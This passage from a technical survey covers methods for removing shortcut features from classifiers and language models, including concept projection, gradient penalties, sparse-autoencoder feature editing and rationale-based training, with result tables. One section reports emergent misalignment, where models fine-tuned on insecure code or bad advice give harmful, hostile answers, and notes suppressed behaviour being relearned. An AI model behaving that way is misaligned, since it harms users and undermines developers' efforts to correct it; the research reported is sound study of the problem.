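The feedback in that table was also generous, since it gave the true rule for each class. A more realistic test used only the instruction to ignore grey, applied to every image. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the overall figure is the average of the three classes, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Stammer and colleagues describe the overall result as a minor advantage and don't discuss this loss. The instruction didn't mention the metal sphere, so the classifier may have come to rely on it more, though results varied by several points between runs.

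### Missed concepts and concept leakage

The accuracy of the concept module limits this approach. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the module's predictions with the true properties of the objects, the corrected classifier was nearly perfect on the test images, so most of the remaining errors came from wrong entries in the table. A shortcut with no column in the table can't appear in the explanation, and a user can't forbid it by name.

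Concept leakage is a subtler problem, in which a concept's score carries information that its name does not suggest. Suppose the score for "cube" is 0.99 when the cube is grey and 0.95 when it is any other colour. A reasoning module that ignores the "grey" column can still detect a grey cube by checking whether the "cube" score is 0.99 or 0.95. The explanation would highlight "cube", as the user wanted, but the prediction would still depend on colour.

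Leakage is most likely when the developer trains both modules together on the class labels, because the concept module can then lower the loss by encoding extra information about the class in its scores. When the developer trains the concept module separately, encoding this information no longer lowers its loss, although its scores may still differ by accident. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would close this channel, but it would also remove the information about how certain the concept module was.

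### Finding a direction for an artefact

Even in a network without a concept table, a concept may correspond to a direction in the activations. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use this idea in a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. They look for artefacts by clustering a network's attribution maps and inspecting the unusual clusters. In ImageNet, they found pictures of garbage trucks with a watermark and pictures of stoles with mannequin heads.

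The next step is to label some images as having the artefact or not, run them through the network and record the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector $v$ that should point from clean images towards images with the artefact. Projective ClArC then changes every activation vector $a$ to

$$a' = a - v\,v^{T}(a - z),$$

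where $z$ is the average activation of clean images. If $v = (1, 0)$, $z = (0.2, 0.5)$ and $a = (3, 2)$, the result is $(0.2, 2)$. The value along the artefact direction becomes that of an average clean image, and everything at right angles to it stays the same. The network needs no further training.

Augmentative ClArC instead adds the artefact direction to the activations of images from all classes and continues training the later layers, so the artefact is no longer evidence for any one class. The earlier layers stay frozen, because training them further could change which direction represents the artefact. The method resembles CAIPI's counterexamples, but it edits activations rather than images.

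Anders and colleagues tested networks on digits with colour as the shortcut. Projecting out the learned direction made the networks more accurate when every test digit had the misleading colour. Projecting out a random direction made them much less accurate, so the learned direction carried relevant information. For the natural artefacts in ImageNet, they mostly tested the correction by adding $v$ to the activations and checking that this had little effect on the network. They acknowledge that this test can't detect when $v$ represents the wrong thing, so they also inspected attribution maps.

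Those maps revealed some failures. The direction learned for a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas captured only part of the pattern. In the "stole" class, the artefact was the rounded corners of some pictures. All the pictures with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so no direction learned from them could separate the corners from the stole. At a late layer, the correction mainly reduced the network's use of the stole, the object it was supposed to recognise.

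### Penalising the gradient along the direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, apply a gradient penalty to the artefact direction. If $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer and $h$ is the direction, their loss is

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a) \cdot h\big)^2.$$

Ross and colleagues penalise the output's sensitivity to marked pixels, while this loss penalises its sensitivity to a small step along $h$, wherever the artefact appears in the image. The penalty can also be applied to a single class. This is useful when a timestamp is a shortcut for recognising a fish but valid evidence for a digital clock, because projection would remove the timestamp for both classes.

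The choice of $h$ matters because the direction that best separates two sets of activations may not be the direction in which the artefact moves them. Suppose that one neuron's activation is $s + n$, where $s$ is the artefact and $n$ is unrelated variation, and another's is $n$. A linear classifier can detect the artefact perfectly by subtracting the second from the first, which gives the direction $(1, -1)$. But adding the artefact changes only the first neuron, so the true direction is $(1, 0)$. Projecting out $(1, -1)$ leaves both neurons at $n + s/2$, so the artefact is still present. A gradient penalty along $(1, -1)$ is zero for any network that weights the two neurons equally, even if its output depends strongly on $s$.

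Dreyer and colleagues therefore use the covariance between each neuron's activation and the artefact label, which gives the right answer in this example. In VGG-16, a standard image network, they added artefacts to images and measured how the activations changed. The cosine similarity between the average change and the covariance direction was over 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from linear classifiers.

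They then compared the corrections on four shortcuts. Two have no location: extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin lesion images. The others are a timestamp on ImageNet photographs and shirt collars, which go with dark hair in a set of celebrity photographs. These are VGG-16's accuracies on test images that all contain the artefact:

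| Correction | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| Gradient penalty on pixels | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Projective ClArC | 77.4% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| Augmentative ClArC | 69.0% | 49.5% | 60.9% | 90.4% |
| Gradient penalty along the direction | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

The pixel penalty was unlikely to work on the first two shortcuts because those artefacts cover the whole image, so a mask for them also covers the evidence. The timestamp is a fairer comparison because the researchers inserted it themselves and knew exactly where it was. On the timestamp, the penalty along the direction scored 13 points higher than the pixel penalty, and 5 and 12 points higher in two other networks. For collars, the difference was at most 2 points.

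Dreyer and colleagues report no significant harm to accuracy on clean images. That is fair for VGG-16, which lost at most 1.9 points, but the other networks lost up to 5.5 points. Like a penalty on pixels, their penalty misses a dependence on the artefact if the output is flat at the training examples.

### Useful features along the same direction

Projective ClArC assumes that clean images hardly vary along the artefact direction. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) checked this on images of skin lesions, where one artefact was bright reflections. Clean images varied considerably along the reflection direction, and those with pale skin or white patches scored high on it. Such patches may matter for the diagnosis, and projection removes information about them along with the reflections.

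Projecting out concept directions can severely reduce a network's accuracy. Doing so for three skin-image artefacts lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.3% to 61.0% in one network and from 85.3% to 51.5% in another. On synthetic pictures of ten kinds of bird, projecting out the directions for ten background objects at once lowered the first network's accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

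Bareeva and colleagues propose correcting an image only when a detector finds the artefact, when the network predicts a class associated with it, or when both conditions hold. Requiring both kept accuracy on clean skin images at 83.0% and 84.4% in these two networks. But if the detector misses an artefact, the shortcut stays in place. When the researchers added a reflection to every test image, a third network scored 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with projection on every image, and only 27.4% when projection required both conditions.

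### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Language models have internal directions too, and sparse autoencoders help researchers find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features are easier to interpret than single neurons.

In a common test, a classifier predicts a person's profession from a short biography. Gender correlates with profession in the training data, so the classifier can use it as a shortcut. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method for this problem, SHIFT, which finds the features that most affect the classifier, has a person judge whether each one is relevant to the task, and sets the irrelevant ones to zero. Some features in this test respond to terms from medicine or academia, while others detect the word "he" or female names.

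*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applied SHIFT to a general-purpose autoencoder and tested it on biographies in which gender no longer predicted profession. The edited classifier identified the profession 88.5% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. However, instead of using a human judge, the researchers used balanced data to find the features that contributed most to gender accuracy. A developer can't do this if all their data contain the shortcut.

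In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), people again choose the gender features by hand, and one variant retrains the final classifier after removing them. Retraining may recover accuracy by making better use of the remaining features. But if the classifier is retrained on the original biographies, it could also learn gender again from any feature people missed.

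### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent a language model from learning it. The developer first finds directions for the unwanted concept, either with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which extracts the main directions of variation in a set of activations. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $V$, at right angles to each other and of length 1, training replaces the activations $a$ at the chosen layers with

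$$a' = a - V V^{T} a.$$

The projection removes the concept from these activations before they reach later layers, so strengthening the concept can't reduce the training loss. The gradient passes back through the same projection and so has no component that would strengthen the concept. The model has to fit the same examples in some other way, ideally one that generalises differently.

Most of the available comparisons concern emergent misalignment. In these experiments, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Writing insecure code is the intended task, and the broader change in behaviour is treated as the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, report results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. After ordinary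 fine-tuning, 4.0% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, and it wrote insecure code in 93.9% of held-out tasks. Concept ablation with principal components cut misaligned answers to 0.5%, but the share of tasks with insecure code also fell, to 84.8%. With a sparse autoencoder, the figures were 2.4% and 87.3%.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute such losses to removing the concept altogether, even where the original model used it legitimately. Their alternative, GRASP, blocks only new reliance on it. They fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and examine how each weight matrix changed. The strongest single pattern in that change has the form $u v^T$, meaning that the layer writes direction $u$ when it reads direction $v$. They then discard the fine-tuned weights and train again, removing this pattern from every gradient $g$:

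$$g' = g - \langle g, u v^T\rangle\, u v^T.$$

After three passes through the data, GRASP produced no misaligned answers and scored 92.3% on the task. It needs no labels for the unwanted concept, but it assumes that the strongest pattern in the weight change is the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this holds when the task is varied and the shortcut is consistent and surprising to the original model. In a classifier with one simple task, the strongest pattern could easily be the task itself, which GRASP would then block.

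In the same experiments, a model relearned behaviour that training had suppressed. In one version, the researchers removed gradients along a direction they had found from labelled answers. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two, almost as high as with ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the rise to the model encoding the same behaviour along new directions. A correction that looks successful after a short training run may therefore fail after a longer one.

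In their other tests, neither ablating activations nor GRASP was better on every measure. They fine-tuned a smaller model on bad medical advice and used the same automatically found directions for both methods. Ablation reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 1.3% and GRASP reduced them to 0.5%, but ablation scored better on the medical task. They trained another model on right-leaning financial posts. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 33.6% to 47.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 45.9% with ablation and 39.7% with GRASP. GRASP produced better financial advice than ordinary fine-tuning, but both scored well below the original model.

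In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and supply the unwanted trait during training. They first train an adapter, a small set of added weights, to produce only that trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the real data. The frozen adapter already accounts for the unwanted part of the examples, so training pushes the second adapter less towards learning it. The developer discards the first adapter before using the model.

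In one test, every training answer was in French and encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, and the aim was to teach the model French without the cipher. Models trained with each of the three variants of the method learned some French without reliably learning the cipher. Across nine such tests in five model families, concept ablation on average gave a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were wide, and the ranking changed considerably from test to test.

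## Text classifiers trained with human rationales

People can mark words more easily than regions of a photograph, and they can also explain a label in a written sentence. Training on either kind of rationale can make text classifiers more accurate on unfamiliar text, but the gains are mostly small and depend on the task, the model and how much of the evidence the rationale covers.

### How rationales enter training

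A common test task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if the premise is "A dog swims" and the hypothesis is "The dog is sleeping in bed", the label is "contradiction". An annotator might highlight "swims" and "sleeping", or write that a dog cannot sleep while it swims.

Explanation regularisation aligns a score for each word with the highlights. BERT, an early language model, and its relatives classify a text from a marker at its start. In every layer, this marker gathers information from each word in proportion to an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, train these weights in the last layer. If $e_i$ is 1 for a relevant word and 0 for any other,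 the target weights and the loss are

$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}, \qquad L = L_{\text{pred}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_{hi} - d_i)^2,$$

where $a_{hi}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ gives to word $i$, and $H$ is the number of heads (parallel sets of weights) under supervision. With two highlighted words out of five, the target is 0.5 for each of the two. Equal weights of 0.2 on all five words would cost 0.30. Other studies align the input gradient, multiplied by the input, instead of attention.

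Another approach trains a model to predict the rationale as well as the label. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, train one network, the extractor, to select words and another, the predictor, to classify the text from those words. The loss adds the predictor's classification error to the extractor's error in matching the human highlights.

Hartmann and Sonntag point out that written explanations can include background knowledge that highlights don't contain. Some systems generate an explanation first and then predict the label from it. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023, *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*) instead train one large language model to produce an explanation in addition to its answer. All these methods need human rationales only during training.

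### ER-Test

To the usual in-distribution tests, which had given mixed results, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, added three kinds of out-of-distribution test:

- **Unseen datasets** contain the same task from another source. A sentiment classifier that learned from short film-review excerpts (a dataset called SST) has to judge Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and long film reviews (Movies). An NLI model that learned from e-SNLI has to classify pairs from MNLI.
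- **Contrast sets** contain test examples with small edits that change their meaning. The model gets credit for an example only if it classifies the original and every edited version correctly.
- **Functional tests** use artificial sentences built from templates to check single abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors.

The model was BigBird, a relative of BERT for long texts, and each result is an average of three runs. Joshi and colleagues scored words by gradient times input, by last-layer attention, or with UNIREX, a learned extractor. They combined each scoring method with six alignment losses: mean squared error, mean absolute error, Huber loss (a mixture of those two), binary cross-entropy, KL divergence and an order loss. The order loss requires only that every highlighted word score at least as high as the highest-scoring unhighlighted one. If a highlighted word scores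 0.2 and the highest unhighlighted word scores 0.4, the loss is $(0.2/0.4 - 1)^2 = 0.25$.

These are some of the results, as accuracy for sentiment and F1 for NLI. SST and e-SNLI are the training sources.

| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
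| Gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

The five classifiers in the table score within half a point of each other on SST but range from 74.7% to 96.2% on Movies, so a developer who looked only at SST could not tell the best from the worst. Absolute error worked best overall for sentiment, but no loss was consistently best for NLI. With gradients, the order loss gave the highest MNLI score but the lowest Movies score. UNIREX often did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because Joshi and colleagues trained its highlights to be plausible but not faithful.

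They report no significant in-distribution gain on either task. The SST results support this better than the e-SNLI results, where F1 rose by up to 2.9 points. That rise would be significant under their own test, applied to the printed means and standard deviations. The NLI models were also weak to begin with, which left them more room to improve. An ordinary BERT trained by Stacey and colleagues on the same kind of data reached about 72% accuracy on MNLI, 17 points above the best guided model here. The difference between F1 and accuracy can hardly explain so large a gap.

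On contrast sets of film reviews, the gradient method with an absolute-error loss raised the share of fully correct sets from 73.9% to 81.5%. On the NLI contrast sets, most of the gradient methods raised accuracy on the edited pairs from 44% to about 52%, but the share of fully correct sets stayed near its starting value of 16.8%, and four of the six losses lowered it. On the functional tests, gradient methods consistently made fewer errors than ordinary training, attention gave mixed results, and UNIREX made more errors.

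### Word lists and small annotation budgets

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the individual highlights with a general list of 170,000 words and phrases that express sentiment. On unseen datasets the list worked about as well as individual highlights, and on the film-review contrast sets it often worked better. It did poorly on the functional tests, where only one of the list-trained models beat ordinary training. For hate speech, the list instead contained names of social groups that the classifier should ignore. With this list, most losses widened the differences in false alarms between groups, but the order loss roughly halved them on all three datasets and raised accuracy on one unseen dataset from 89.4% to 92.8%.

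Only 5% of SST, about 350 excerpts, may need highlights. Joshi and colleagues chose the examples in which an ordinary model's highest importance scores were lowest, and accuracy on Movies reached 96.5%, compared with 95.5% when every example had highlights. A random 5% gave 92.4%. A random 15% gave only 86.2%, which is below ordinary training. It is hard to see why more highlights would do harm, so three runs per setting may be too few. On the functional tests, highlighting only some of the examples never beat ordinary training.

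Joshi and colleagues timed crowd workers to compare the two kinds of annotation. Labelling an example took 141 seconds, highlighting one whose label was known took 110, and doing both took 263. They conclude that, starting from 1,000 labelled examples, 30 minutes of highlighting gives about the same performance on average as 24 hours of labelling. This would be remarkable, since half an hour is enough to highlight only 16 examples. The contrast-set results suggest instead that the two performed alike because neither had helped. The share of fully correct sets was 71.8% at the start, 72.2% after the highlighting and 71.6% after the 24 hours of labelling. After 48 hours of labelling it was 77.1%.

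### The sentiment experiment with 15 runs

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) repeated ER-Test's sentiment experiment with the same type of model and 15 runs per method. With attention-based explanations and an absolute-error loss, F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on Movies and from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp. ER-Test had reported gains of 6.3 and 2.7 points of accuracy, so most of the original effect disappeared.

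The remaining gain came largely from avoiding bad runs. The standard deviation on Movies fell from 4.4 to 2.4, and the 2.1-point gain there is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Fewer bad runs would still help a developer who can't test on the new data and so can't recognise a bad run.

### Supervised attention for language inference

Stacey and colleagues found smaller improvements on NLI than ER-Test did, but their results are much more reliable because they trained on about 550,000 examples and averaged 25 runs. Their targets combined highlighted words with words from written explanations. Training all 12 heads in BERT's last layer on these targets improved accuracy, but training only the best three worked better, probably because heads have different functions.

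With three heads, accuracy on the training source (SNLI) rose from 89.8% to 90.2%. It also rose on MNLI, from about 72.4% to 73.3%, and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple rules of thumb fail, from 56.8% to 58.4%. On ANLI, which has longer premises and was written by people to be difficult for models, accuracy fell from 31.8% to 31.4%. When the researchers shuffled the target weights among the words, accuracy on SNLI and MNLI fell below that of ordinary training, so the gain did not come merely from constraining attention.

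Supervision may help by making the model rely more on the premise. Models trained on SNLI often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, because annotators wrote the hypotheses in predictable ways. Ordinary BERT gave 23% of its last-layer attention to the premise and the separator after it, and supervising all 12 heads raised this to 51%. Attention is an unreliable measure of reliance, as the picture-question experiments showed, but the accuracy results are also consistent with this explanation. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, twice the gain on SNLI as a whole.

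DeBERTa, a stronger model, improved much less, from 92.6% to 92.7% on SNLI. It had less room to improve and may already have been using most of the information in the explanations.

### Incomplete rationales and the cost of full alignment

Carton and colleagues asked whether human highlights contain enough information to classify a text. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, an ordinary BERT was right 68% of the time with the whole text and 74% with only the highlighted sentences. This advantage disappeared once they had deleted about 40% of the highlighted words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words reduced accuracy much less.

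The usual loss for predicting rationales penalises missed words and extra words equally. On MultiRC, training with it gave 67.0% accuracy, about a point below ordinary training. Carton and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss on highlighted words by up to five, selected whole sentences instead of single words, and marked unselected words as unimportant rather than hiding them. The best combination of these changes reached 71.2% accuracy. It found 78% of the highlighted words, up from 53%, while the share of its selections that were correct rose only from 42% to 45%.

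Gains on the other datasets were smaller. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.5% on FEVER, which asks whether a passage supports a claim, and from 89.7% to 90.1% on e-SNLI, where the change was not significant. These results are the best of 36 to 72 variants per dataset, which favours the new methods, and all the accuracies were measured on in-distribution data.

Some highlights leave out evidence that the model needs. For example, a FEVER annotator checking the claim that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. did not highlight the statement that it belongs to the Wanda Group, which would help to refute the claim. On MultiRC, BERT answered incorrectly from 26% of the highlights alone, but it answered 27% of those questions correctly when given the whole text. Leaving such highlights out of training made almost no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on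 the other two datasets, possibly because fewer rationales remained to learn from.

Highlights can also contain their own shortcut. In e-SNLI, the instructions to annotators depended on the label, so the choice of highlighted words can reveal the answer. BERT trained on the highlighted words alone classified them almost perfectly, but this accuracy is a poor measure of how well it understood the sentences.

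Ferreira and colleagues tested strict alignment with human rationales in sentiment classification by requiring the explanation loss to stay close to its lowest possible value. With gradient times input as the word score, F1 fell from 91.0 to 75.8 on Movies and from 94.4 to 89.0 on Yelp. Last-layer attention met a similar requirement with almost no drop in F1, but it constrains only the final layer, so earlier layers can still use any words. When the constraint reached the rest of the network, restricting the model to the highlighted words excluded evidence it needed.

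### Other tasks and newer small models

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested attention alignment more widely, with four models (BERT, the newer ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 14 versions of six datasets. Average F1 improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset version. Only ten of those improvements were consistent across three runs, five of them with BERT and none with GPT-Neo.

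The clearest out-of-distribution gain was in recognising whether a sentence contains an argument. BERT's F1 rose by 14% on new topics and 1% on familiar ones, relative to ordinary training. The researchers note that ordinary classifiers tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics, and highlighting the argument itself should discourage that. But Pythia and GPT-Neo gained nothing from the same highlights. Both process text from left to right, so each word can attend only to earlier words, which may make the alignment loss harder to satisfy.

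In a hate-speech dataset with several annotators per text, highlights of every word that any annotator marked usually worked better than highlights of only the words they all marked. This agrees with Carton and colleagues' finding that missing words do more damage than extra words.

Carton and colleagues had also predicted fairly well which of their datasets would benefit, by measuring how accurately a model classifies the highlights alone. Kamp and colleagues used a similar measure, the change in the model's confidence when it is given only the highlights, but it did not reliably predict the gains. So a developer can't yet tell from a set of highlights whether training on them will be worthwhile.

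### Written explanations and planted cues

Stacey and colleagues report that three earlier methods of using written explanations for natural language inference (NLI) gave no significant improvement. A fourth, LIREx, generates an explanation for each possible label before choosing a label. Their adapted version of LIREx raised accuracy by 1.0 point on SNLI but lowered it by 0.9 on MNLI. A system that depends on its own explanations also has to write good ones about unfamiliar text. Stacey and colleagues avoided this requirement by using explanations only to guide attention during training.

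Ludan and colleagues planted misleading cues in the training data of large language models. They report that models trained to write explanations as well as answers were more robust to these cues than models trained only to answer.

Suppose that every contradiction in the training data contains a certain punctuation mark. A model trained only on labels can reach a very low loss by checking for the mark, after which training hardly changes it. If the model must also explain the contradiction, for example by writing that a dog cannot sleep while it swims, it still has to process both sentences, because the mark does not help it choose those words. But it could write a sound explanation and still base its answer on the punctuation. If this cue appears in every contradiction and nowhere else, this causes no training errors. If the cue fails in one example out of ten, it causes some, and the model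 can improve its answers with the information it already needs for the explanations. The benefit of training on explanations should therefore depend on how strong the cue is and on whether the model is capable enough to learn to explain the task.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can now supply the explanations. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) found GPT-3's explanations competitive with those of crowd workers on common-sense questions and NLI, though the prompts included the correct answer and the model only had to justify it. Early results were uneven. When Carton and colleagues asked GPT-3 why one sentence pair was neutral, it described what the other labels would mean and then defined "neutral", which gives a classifier almost nothing beyond the label. The explanations people prefer also aren't necessarily better to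 train on.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to describe the shortcuts a classifier might learn, rather than the evidence it should use. The language model reads training examples without their labels and writes short programs that check for surface patterns, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The researchers use statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label. GPT-4o then edits each pattern out of some examples while preserving their meaning, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes. For patterns whose removal changes predictions, they retrain the classifier on groups that balance pattern and label.

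BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested on MNLI, and RoBERTa, a better-trained variant, relied on six. Retraining raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. On a collection of online comments, worst-group accuracy reached 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled groups. The HANS gain is far larger than the 1.6 points reported by Stacey and colleagues. The training data differ, but highlights are also badly suited to the shortcut HANS tests, predicting that one sentence implies another because they share most of their words. "The judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge" share every word, so highlighting the right words doesn't show that their order matters.

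On sentiment, the same procedure found no shortcut that the classifiers used, and retraining on the candidate patterns didn't help. If sentiment classifiers make little use of such shortcuts, rationales have little to correct. That would help explain the small gains in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment.

The older gains from highlights therefore only partly hold up. The models that Kamp and colleagues used, with 110 to 160 million parameters, are also tiny by current standards. Work on larger models has mostly used other methods. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained versions of Gemma and Llama to resist misleading cues in their prompts. The models followed cues less but did not learn which cues deserve attention, which is information a good rationale would add.

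*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) plants misleading features, such as a date that has no bearing on whether the answer is correct, in 10% or 90% of the training data. The tasks are answering questions about documents, solving mathematics problems and following instructions. Training a current model on these data with and without written explanations, at both proportions, would show whether the benefit that Ludan and colleagues reported still holds.

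## Tests with random and irrelevant explanations

Training on human rationales may help a classifier because the rationales teach it which evidence to use, or because the extra loss term stops it from fitting the training data so closely. In the second case, any similar term would work. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by keeping the method and replacing the rationales with meaningless ones. When Stacey and colleagues did this for natural language inference, their gain disappeared. In visual question answering, where guidance had produced some of its largest gains on shifted data, meaningless cues worked as well as human ones.

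### Answering questions without looking at the picture

The visual question answering (VQA) models in these experiments are classifiers. They combine the question $Q$ with the regions that an object detector finds in the picture $I$, give every answer on a fixed list, such as "yes", "tennis" or "2", a score between 0 and 1, and choose the answer with the highest score. The model should learn $P(a \mid Q, I)$, the probability of answer $a$ given both question and picture. But it can do well in training with only $P(a \mid Q)$, which is how often each answer goes with that sort of question.

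VQA-CP changes the answer frequencies between training and test. Among yes-or-no questions, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" at test. Suppose "no" is right 70% of the time in training and 30% at test. A model that always answers "no" scores 70% in training and 30% at test, while one that guesses at random averages 50% on both. A model can therefore improve at test by relying less on the training frequencies, even if it learns nothing about the pictures.

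### The same gain from random cues

HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR) train a VQA model to be more sensitive to the regions that people consider important. Shrestha and colleagues applied both methods to a standard model, UpDn, with different cues. The human cues give each region an importance score. The inverted cues subtract that score from 1, so for a question about bananas the wall matters more than the fruit. The random cues are numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A further version used a penalty with no cues at all. These are accuracies on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs, where "other" excludes yes-or-no and number questions:

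| Training | Training data | Shifted test | Test, yes/no | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9% | 48.2% | 65.2% | 47.5% |
| HINT, inverted cues | 71.2% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 47.1% |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0% | 48.1% | 66.9% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9% | 49.1% | 70.3% | 48.0% |
| SCR, inverted cues | 75.7% | 49.2% | 73.4% | 46.4% |
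| SCR, random cues | 70.0% | 49.1% | 74.7% | 45.1% |
| Penalty without cues | 78.0% | 48.9% | 69.8% | 47.8% |

Within each method, the choice of cues changed accuracy on the shifted test by at most 0.2 points. Drawing new random cues on every pass through the data also made no difference, so the model didn't have to favour the same regions consistently. The versions of HINT with human and random cues were both right or both wrong on about 91% of test questions, while the version with human cues agreed with the ordinary model on 84%.

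The penalty without cues adds a term that rewards low scores for every answer, including the correct one:

$$L = \text{BCE}(p, a_{\text{gt}}) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(p, 0).$$

Here $p$ is the list of answer scores, $a_{\text{gt}}$ is the correct answer, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. Shrestha and colleagues needed to apply this to only 1% of the training data.

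It is odd that this works, because a model that minimised the loss perfectly would give the same answers as before. If an answer is right in a fraction $t$ of similar cases, its best score under this loss is $t/(1+\lambda)$, which is half of $t$ when $\lambda = 1$, and halving every score leaves the order unchanged. The gain probably comes from stopping training well before the loss reaches its minimum. The extra term's gradient with respect to the logit (the score before it is mapped to the range from 0 to 1) is nine times as large for a score of 0.9 as for a score of 0.1. A short training run would therefore mostly weaken the answers that the model already favours, such as "no".

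Shrestha and colleagues argue that HINT and SCR both damage the model's memory of the training frequencies, which helps when the frequencies change. Training accuracy fell in every version. On the ordinary VQA dataset, where the frequencies stay the same, accuracy on new questions fell from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 62.6%. HINT's published gain on that dataset appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned on the whole training set instead of just the questions with human cues.

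The results by question type support this explanation. As in HINT's original results, most of the improvement came on yes-or-no questions, and no version gained more than 0.8 points on "other" questions. SCR scored 2.9 points higher on "other" questions with human cues than with random ones, but it lost this advantage on yes-or-no questions, so the difference doesn't appear in the totals. The penalty without cues did almost as well as human cues on "other" questions, so the human cues mainly avoided harm that the random ones caused.

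A model that stops using a shortcut can lose accuracy on data where the shortcut works. This weakens one part of Shrestha and colleagues' argument, that a model that really used the right regions would improve on both training and test data. The fall in training accuracy counts against HINT and SCR mainly because meaningless cues produced a similar fall and the same gain in test accuracy.

The human cues also had little effect on what the model relied on. After HINT training, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores was 0.10, up from 0.01. For 70% of the model's correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant regions. The experiment is strong evidence that HINT's gain did not come from relying on the right regions, but it can't show what would happen if a model did rely on them.

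### VISFIS and the random-cue test

Ying and colleagues designed VISFIS with this test in mind. It combines four losses. Sufficiency trains the model on pictures with the unimportant regions hidden, and Uncertainty trains it on pictures with the important regions hidden. Invariance penalises the input gradient on regions that people marked as unimportant, and Align rewards the gradient's similarity to the human importance scores.

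They used three datasets, each divided so that answer frequencies changed at test. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks, GQA has questions generated from annotated photographs, and VQA-HAT has the kind of human attention maps that HINT used. For VQA-HAT, they scored only the "other" questions, which removes the easy gains on yes-or-no questions. These are accuracies on the shifted tests with UpDn:

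| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| Hiding random regions | 39.08% | 31.65% | 29.34% |
| HINT | 37.96% | 31.99% | 27.38% |
| SCR | 37.31% | 31.61% | 28.26% |
| VISFIS, human cues | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VISFIS, random cues | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

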